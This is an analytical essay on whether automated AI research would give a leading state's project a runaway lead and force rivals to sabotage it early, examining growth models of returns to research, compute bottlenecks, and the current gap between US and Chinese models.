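# Automated AI Research and the Closing Window for Sabotage

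## The argument and the terms it needs

Automated AI research is AI research and development that AI systems carry out from start to finish without human involvement. Some strategists and AI researchers argue that the first project to achieve it would gain a growing lead over all its competitors, because its systems would design better successors, which would design better ones in turn. Some of them also conclude that a state that intends to sabotage the leading project has to do so early, before the project is out of reach. Sabotage here means any hostile act, from covert interference to military strikes, that slows, degrades or stops a rival's AI project. The disruption window is the period in which sabotage could still keep a project from gaining a lasting advantage. The best-known proposal built on this reasoning is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals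 respond to any bid for sole AI dominance with sabotage.

### Assisted and automated research

AI research combines ideas, code, experiments and computing power. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster if it saw its training examples in a different order. Someone writes the code and trains a small model to see whether the change helps. Most such ideas fail. Those that work go into a large training run, which uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a new model. Researchers then test that model and use the results to help decide what to try next.

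*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) states that leading AI companies spend the vast majority of their budgets on computing power rather than on researchers or data. Adding researchers, human or artificial, therefore does not speed up a project in proportion to their number, since they all need chips to test their ideas.

In AI-assisted research, people set the direction and AI systems speed up parts of the work. The leading companies worked this way in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit research group, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times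 the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants, though METR saw some signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the overall pace had not quite doubled. Either people overrate their own gains, or AI speeds up parts of the work that are not holding projects back. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement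 that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He also gave METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Companies and reporters use the word "automated" more loosely. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments "as directed by humans". Under the definition above, that is still assisted research. In August 2026, Anthropic credited AI systems with 26 percent of its AI research and development, but this is also assisted research because the systems worked under high-level human supervision.

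Hendrycks and colleagues make the same distinction. They reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for a large population of AIs that autonomously designs the next generation of AI. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed would give a project the labour of roughly a million human researchers. From this they cautiously take an overall speedup of tenfold, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

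### From Good's explosion to a contest between states

Hendrycks and colleagues trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that a machine with human capabilities would soon outstrip its makers. The British mathematician Irving John Good explained how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He wrote that an ultra-intelligent machine would far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he added that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

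Good's reasoning shows that the machine could improve on its own design, but not that each improvement would make the next one easier, which an intelligence explosion requires. His reasoning also doesn't involve rivals. He was in a hurry because, as he claims at the start of his paper, human survival depends on building such a machine early.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added competition to the argument by asking whether the front-runner in AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". He defined this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Writers on international relations usually use the term a little more narrowly, for a position so strong that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, can effectively resist.

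Readers immediately disagreed about how a project could gain a decisive advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter offered the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as a near example. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and that a few atomic bombs would not have defeated it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give such an advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. From then on, the argument depended mostly on how fast AI would improve. Christiano has since moved towards expecting rapid progress. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he predicted much faster gains within a year or two,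 as AI starts to automate AI research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to competition between great powers. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that the United States therefore had to develop it before China.

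In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider the same race from the position of the state that is losing it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They argue that a recursion could produce a "strategic monopoly", in which one state controls the fate of all the others, and that even a recursion without an explosion might put the leader ahead for years or indefinitely. Merely pursuing such an advantage could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". GovAI's paper makes a similar but milder argument that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, and that the prospect alone could provoke international conflict.

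### The argument in numbered form

Put as a chain of premises, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Automated AI research makes progress self-sustaining: its own results supply enough new research effort to keep the pace from falling.
2. The leader's capability gap then grows beyond a rival's reach.
3. Past some point, sabotage no longer works.
4. Before that point, a rival can see the danger and act effectively against it.

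Therefore, a rival that means to disrupt the leader's project must do so before that point.

Suppose states A and B run competing AI projects, and A is six months ahead. While people direct the research on both sides, A's systems are better than B's by six months of ordinary progress. On 1 January, A automates its research and its pace rises tenfold. B continues at the old pace and reaches the same stage on 1 July, by which time A has made five years of ordinary progress since January. The time lead, which is how many months earlier A reaches a given capability, is still six months. The capability gap, which is how much better A's systems are than B's at the same moment, has grown from six months of ordinary progress to five years.

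If progress is not self-sustaining, A's pace jumps and then falls back as improvements become harder to find. B goes through the same burst half a year later and the gap narrows again, so B has no reason to treat the automation of research as a deadline. The gap might still widen for another reason, such as A having many more chips, but B's deadline would then depend on the chips.

A gap can also be wide without being impossible to close. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that there is no threshold that gives supremacy to whoever reaches it a week early. The size of the gap matters, and a rival whose systems stay nearly as good is unlikely to lose its independence. If B can steal a copy of A's best model in May, most of the five years disappear, and B can wait. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and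 Futerman, 2024) adds that if superintelligence improved military power only gradually, other states could build their own and keep rough parity.

A wide gap does not by itself make sabotage useless either. Suppose that on 1 April, three months after A automates, B halts A's whole project for six months. B automates on 1 July as before, and has drawn level by 1 October, when A resumes. A six-month standstill cancels a six-month lead after automation just as it would have before. Merely destroying work would set A back much less, because after automating A could redo six months of progress at the old pace in under three weeks. The claim that sabotage stops working therefore needs a separate reason why B could no longer impose a standstill. Perhaps A's new systems would defend the project too well, or A could by then retaliate overwhelmingly.

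Katzke and Futerman argue that attacks would have to come before superintelligence exists, because if deterrence were still possible afterwards, superintelligence would not have given a decisive military advantage. This is true by definition, so it does not establish when the window for sabotage closes. A decisive advantage might arrive years after AI systems take over the research, and sabotage could still work during those years.

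The remaining premise is that a rival can see the danger and act in time. B has to know that A is close to automating its research, understand what would follow, and have some means of setting A back by more than a few weeks. If B lacks any of these, advice to act early is no use to it, even though it may face a deadline. This premise is also in tension with the claim about the gap. Delaney notes that if capabilities rise too fast, the rival may be blindsided, and if they rise too slowly, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. The argument therefore works only if the pace falls between these extremes. Delaney thinks a rise over months to years would probably leave China, the rival in his example, time to notice and respond.

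### Prediction, rationality and recommendation

The conclusion applies only to a rival that already intends to disrupt a project, and it leaves open whether any state will or should do so. Writers on the subject often confuse it with three stronger claims: that rivals will act early, that acting early would be rational for them, and that they should do it. An analyst could consistently accept the first two claims and reject the third, believing that B will attack A's project in December and that attacking improves B's chances of survival, but that the attack would be a disaster for everyone else.

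Hendrycks and colleagues predict outright that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" and that China would not sit idle while the United States built superintelligence. Their historical examples support this less clearly. They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases people saw a window closing, but no attack followed. Delaney is more doubtful. He estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, about 60 percent that China would then launch attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months, and about 60 percent that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is roughly 25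 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that a forecast can be unlikely even when each step it depends on is likely.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would undo a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, and if states care above all about their own survival, then risking a war to stop an American project "would be a rational response" for China or Russia, particularly if they judged that a limited attack would stay limited. A rival would hold back, they write, if it did not understand what superintelligence means, if the project stayed secret, or if it believed it could win the race itself. They take their two assumptions from advocates of an American race to superintelligence, without defending them, to show those advocates that their own reasoning gives rivals a motive to attack.

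The same reasoning has led to opposing recommendations about what states should do. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping the threat of sabotage credible and orderly to deter any bid for monopoly. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China should agree not to race and verify that both comply. Delaney, who complains that responses to *Superintelligence Strategy* have confused its forecast with its advice, thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long delay, and how much one minds a future that the United States shares with China. None of those questions is about AI research, and people who accept all four premises could still answer them differently.

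## When AI research starts to sustain itself

In the example of states A and B, A kept up its tenfold pace for six months after it automated its research. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so A could do this only if each improvement added enough research effort to make up for the next one being harder. Economists compare these two effects using a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, and most work on self-improving AI adapts it.

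### The growth equation

Software efficiency, S, is the amount of AI work that a given quantity of computing power can do. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good system. "Software" here covers every source of AI progress other than computing power, including algorithms, training data and the methods that adapt a trained model to a task. Research effort, R, is the work that goes into improving it. The equation has essentially this form in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

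growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

where a, λ and β are constants. The constant λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at once. With λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. With λ = 0.6, twice the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because people who work side by side duplicate one another's results or have to wait for them. The constant β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same team makes progress only 0.71 times as fast once S has doubled.

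While people do the research, R grows when companies hire. Suppose R doubles every 12 months and S every 8 months. S can keep growing at a steady rate only if the gain from extra effort exactly cancels the growing difficulty, which happens when S doubles λ/β times for every doubling of R. That ratio is the returns to research, r, and here it is 1.5. When R grows steadily, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times S doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. Economists can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, before any project automates its research.

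Automation changes where R comes from. An automated project has as many researchers as its chips can run. If it has computing power for 10,000 of them, and they find a way to halve the power that each one needs, the project now has 20,000 researchers without having bought a chip. With computing power fixed, R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R turns the equation into

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

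If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as S rises. Growth is steady if r equals 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

### Three values of r

Suppose λ = 1, r = 2, and the first doubling of S after automation takes 3 months. Each later doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes 0.71 times as long.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
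|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.41 times | 2 times | 2.69 times |
| Time needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 0.71 times | the same | 1.35 times |
| First five doublings, in months | 3.0, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0, 4.0, 5.4, 7.3, 9.8 |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 10 months | 30 months | 13 years |

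With r = 2, the doubling times add up to about 10 months however many doublings there are, so the equation gives infinite efficiency within a year, which no chip can deliver. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that r must fall to zero at the physical limit of what a fixed amount of hardware can do. An explosion would therefore end, but nobody knows how far that limit lies above the efficiency of the first automated researchers.

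Research still gets harder in the r = 2 column. Good's intelligence explosion can happen even if each improvement makes the next one harder, as long as the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example with r = 0.7 where the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems when they wrote, including growth from buying more chips. A project whose progress isn't self-sustaining could therefore still have a remarkable first year, though its rivals would have a better chance of catching up later than if r were 2.

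### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data on r come from computer vision. The research institute Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and put r at 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Their own rough estimate for algorithms in general is 4, based on the typical algorithm becoming 28 percent more efficient each year while the number of programmers grew by about 7 percent, but they warn readers not to trust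 it much.

The figure of 1.4 measures only how efficiently a system can be trained. An automated project also benefits from anything else that makes its AI researchers more productive, so Eth and Davidson raise the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, and by up to another two for gains in capability. This gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments and an automated project with fixed hardware would not. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody slows it down, although their range includes values below 1.

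Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, go through the adjustments one at a time.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable systems (times 2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains (times 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
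| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with easy gains to find (times 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits (minus 0.5) | 1.2 |

The fraction in the fifth step compares two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found 16 months. The other adjustments rest mostly on judgement. The upward steps nearly triple the starting figure and the downward steps undo almost all of that increase, so modest changes to any of them would move the result to the other side of 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress at first speeds up by itself.

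They then simulate a scenario in which AI systems replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. From small surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, they estimate that software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The speedup is far less than 900 because the copies still share the same chips for their experiments. By their measure, software had recently been doubling every 3 months, so at the median speedup the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days.

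With all their median values, their formula gives a mild acceleration. The doubling time shortens from 11 days to about 10, then lengthens as software nears its limits, reaching more than a month by the end of the year. That year has about 26 doublings, compared with four in a normal one. If there were no feedback and labour stayed at 900 times its old level, there would be about 11. So the feedback more than doubles the year's progress, but mainly by keeping the pace from dropping after the initial jump.

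Those 26 doublings amount to six and a half years of software progress, or a little over three years of total progress, since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent gains to software. All their simulations together give about a 60 percent chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten. On this model, the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues described as cautious therefore looks unlikely, unless growth in computing power adds substantially to progress. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

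### Whether experiments set the limit

The strongest objection to these estimates is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and all of the estimates assume a fixed number of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch's researchers, who argue that if thinking and experiments depend on each other, an acceleration can last only until computing power runs short. They say they know of no good estimate of how strong this dependence is.

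Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of computing power. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually caps output, however many researchers there are. For example, suppose labour and computing power have equal weight, and labour grows 900-fold, as in the scenario above, while computing power stays the same. Total research effort then grows 240-fold if σ is 2 and 30-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it less than doubles, and adding a million more researchers would make almost no difference.

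Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ equals 1, only labour's share of the research counts, so when that share is half, λ has to be more than twice β. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ equals 1 and the share is half, and their r of 1.2 already accounts for that share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a share of 0.7 for research in general, based on US research spending data. If σ is below 1, there is no explosion unless software becomes easier to improve as it gets better. Whitfill and Wu think such a trend implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own.

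To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, the two inputs can replace each other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the company's largest model, instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the largest models grew so quickly, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

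The same data thus support either answer, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also thin, with only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Later work by Epoch suggests that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. The wrong ratio would not affect their estimates if the true ratio was constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over time. The version with large experiments would be affected most, because it in effect assumes that a company could always run the same number of them.

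Defenders of the software explosion reply that as training becomes more efficient, a project can run more experiments of a given size on the same chips. Eth and Davidson add that researchers can often learn from small experiments, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better, catch bugs before running them and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Some ways of improving AI systems, such as better prompting, need little computing power.

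These replies work if small experiments are informative enough. If useful experiments have to be close to the size of the best current model, more efficient training does not help much, because a project that uses its efficiency gains to build larger models also needs larger experiments. Small experiments would then have to become steadily better at predicting the results of large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to make such predictions does not change the conditions for an explosion.

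Davidson and Houlden answer this better by pointing out that the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs did not grow much in the past either, because those runs grew along with the supply of chips. Software still improved, so freezing the supply of chips might slow a project less than one would expect from the growth in raw computing power.

The months it takes to train each new model could also slow the loop. Eth and Davidson argue that a project can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the next run can take a third as long and still use ten times as much effective computing power. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed. Training time looks like a smaller problem than experiments, although Davidson and Houlden assume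 that training runs can keep getting shorter.

### How strong the loop is now

Both Forethought papers were published in 2025 and describe a future in which AI systems have already taken over the research. In September 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, including Althoff, Whitfill and Wu, tried to measure the feedback in today's research. Their paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. It combines three quantities: how much research effort it takes to improve algorithms, how much algorithmic improvements raise AI capabilities, and how much those capability gains add to research effort.

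The first is roughly 1. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, and so have staff numbers and the computing power for experiments. This is close to an estimate of r, except that it counts computing power as part of the effort. The second comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. Making algorithms twice as efficient adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, so each point must add about 15 percent.

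Data on the third quantity are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Surveyed engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them almost no benefit, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, and progress would slow if outside inputs stopped growing.

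Even the 9 percent is probably too high. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely exaggerated. If the true gain was twofold, the figure falls to about 4 percent. AI would have had to make engineers roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold over those 16 points. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees reported to METR would be enough, but the company's overall pace had not quite doubled, even with a growing supply of chips.

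Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, believe that the benefit per point is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding systems grew a hundredfold in six months. If AI labour is suddenly so much more plentiful, the historical average understates what the latest models contribute. But research effort would also be growing much faster than before, and unless algorithms improve faster too, the measured returns to that effort will fall.

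Their model also suggests how far automation would have to go. In it, the benefit of better AI depends on the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI researchers, and on how much a smarter researcher is worth compared with more of the same kind. The available estimates of that worth, from 2023, imply that a company would cross the threshold only if it spent between half and nearly all of its research budget on running AI researchers. At the upper end, it would have almost no money left for experiments. This calculation leaves out the gain from running each AI researcher more cheaply, which is the main source of growth in the Forethought papers. Cunningham and colleagues treat that gain as a separate loop, which could be enough to cross the threshold even if the main loop falls short.

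So far, that second loop looks weak. METR tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human programmers cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. If this holds for larger models, a company cannot keep its research going just by running more copies of the same system. More capable agents, though, might find improvements that these ones missed.

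Feedback can also be strong for a while and then fade, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, if training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI systems can improve only one, the whole process would be only twice as efficient even if that step needed no computing power at all. Human researchers could cause a similar delay if AI systems did most research tasks but not all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models this by separating two effects of better AI, which gets more research from the same chips and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Since the tasks in the model depend on one another, more output on the automated ones does little to make up for a shortage of the rest. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power, so it can show when AI labour could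 replace human labour but not whether experiments would then slow research down.

The supply of chips can also grow. More capable systems earn more money, which pays for more computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push a project over the threshold even if software alone did not. They expect it to work more slowly because it depends on investment and construction. In the United States, companies cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 gave a low probability to a sharp acceleration by any route. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 8 percent. Much of the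 evidence that AI speeds up research is more recent than that survey.

If AI progress begins to sustain itself, it may be uneven. AI systems improve fastest at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as writing code and making algorithms more efficient, and these skills in turn speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in these narrow skills is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration in AI abilities. A project could then pull far ahead of its rivals in programming and mathematics while its lead grew more slowly in fields that are harder to test, including much of what matters in war.

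## Whether a lead of a few months grows beyond reach

Self-sustaining progress does not by itself put A out of B's reach, because B can also automate its research and then make the same gains. B's prospects depend on how far A moves ahead in the meantime and whether B can catch up afterwards. As the first example showed, the time lead is a poor predictor of both.

### One time lead, three capability gaps

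The growth equation also gives the gap after B has automated. Suppose A automates on 1 January and B on 1 July. Both have the same fixed number of chips, B learns nothing from A, and software can improve without limit. Each project's efficiency is 1 on the day it automates and first doubles three months later. As before, λ is 1.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of A and B on 1 July | 5.8 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 3.4 and 1 |
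| Efficiency of A and B on 1 October | 68 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 5.3 and 2 |
| Ratio of A to B, July then October | 5.8, then 34 | 4, then 4 | 3.4, then 2.6 |
| Difference between A and B, July then October | 4.8, then 66 | 3, then 6 | 2.4, then 3.3 |

A stays six months ahead of B in every column, since B repeats A's history half a year later. With r = 2, A's efficiency doubles more and more times in six months. By early November the equation gives A infinite efficiency, while B is still less than three times as efficient as when it started. With r = 1, efficiency always doubles twice in six months. With r = 0.7, it doubles fewer times in six months as time goes on, and the ratio of A's efficiency to B's shrinks.

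These ratios can be converted into differences between past models. Cunningham and colleagues give a figure of 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per doubling. At that rate, a 34-fold gap, or about five doublings, is 23 points, nearly the distance between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) in Epoch AI's published scores. A fourfold gap is 9 points, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The conversion assumes that the relationship in past models still holds after automation, which nobody can check yet.

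With r = 0.7, the ratio between the two projects falls but the difference still widens. Which matters more depends on how the projects use their systems. If A's systems search for weaknesses in B's networks while B's systems repair them, the ratio matters more, because B's workforce has to keep pace with A's. If A wants to run many weapons programmes at once, the difference matters more, because it determines how many A can run in addition to everything B is doing. If a single weapon would settle the contest, the time lead matters most, because A would have that weapon six months before B whatever r is.

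### The dispute over "only months"

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They point out that AI may never make a sudden jump. By their account, capabilities advanced between 2022 and 2025 at a pace other countries could adapt to, and China stayed only about six months behind the United States.

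In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a country that automated its research could expand its research effort enough to leap ahead to superintelligence. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said that progress would obviously be very different if AI could do a decade of research in a year or a month.

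A reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article makes the same point about accelerating progress. Its author concedes that if everyone could be confident that the gap would stay small, states would have less reason to sabotage one another.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a six-month lag under human-led research is weak evidence about the gap after automation. But the table shows that their conclusion also depends on r being high enough or B having too few chips, and they offer no evidence for either. Amodei and Altman were describing what they expect from technology that their companies sell. Hendrycks and Khoja add that no state can base its security on the hope that these companies are wrong. That is a good reason for a cautious government to worry, but it shows only that the gap might grow.

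### How far behind rivals are now

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months.

More recent figures compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how far China is behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day since January and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. The lag rises to six months if the open model has to outscore the closed one it is catching up with, rather than come close enough that the difference could be chance.

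The capability gap was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score grows by 14 points a year, so 8 points is almost seven months of progress, and four months is probably too short.

The true gap may be larger still. Companies do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private benchmarks, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, adds that the usual comparisons run every model in a simple standard set-up instead of the software its developers trained it to use.

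The lag also varies by skill, and cyberattack skills bear most directly on a contest between states. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which includes results for GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

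The gap had therefore narrowed in months, but it may well have widened in capability. In April 2026, between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever observed. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. A later Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint test by the two institutes, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A lead of a few months can therefore mean a large gap in capability when the leader has just sped up, although people still directed the research in this case.

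The narrower gap in months may not have lasted either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 result placing Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

### Theft, imitation and limits

The table assumes that B learns nothing from A. In practice, the quickest way for B to catch up is to steal the weights of A's best model. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely do this if it wanted to, and Delaney adds that if a rival can still steal weights deep into an intelligence explosion, there may never be a large gap. Suppose that on 1 July B steals a month-old copy of A's system, which contains all of A's progress up to the date of the copy. With r = 1, A then stays only about a quarter more efficient than B. With r = 2, the theft cuts A's advantage on 1 October from 34-fold to about threefold, but the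 advantage grows to 26-fold by 1 November, so B would have to keep stealing to stay close.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson says that keeping out spies and hackers is hard. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that it would become much easier after automation, because no human would hold the important secrets and so there would be nobody to bribe or recruit. A project further into an intelligence explosion would also be much better at defending its networks. The commenter concluded that a head start of months might be enough for even a small country to outgrow the rest, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument assumes that the AI systems never leak and that the company needs no people with access to its computers. Wildeford and Delaney are less certain, since AI could improve attack as well as defence. But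 if the commenter is right, B's chance to steal is greatest before A automates. That is also when a stolen copy loses its value fastest if r is high.

B can also copy ideas without stealing anything. Forethought's essay cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing that the model did better when given more computing power to think, and Davidson argues that this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. If a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Distillation has limits, and The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on the harder cyber tasks.

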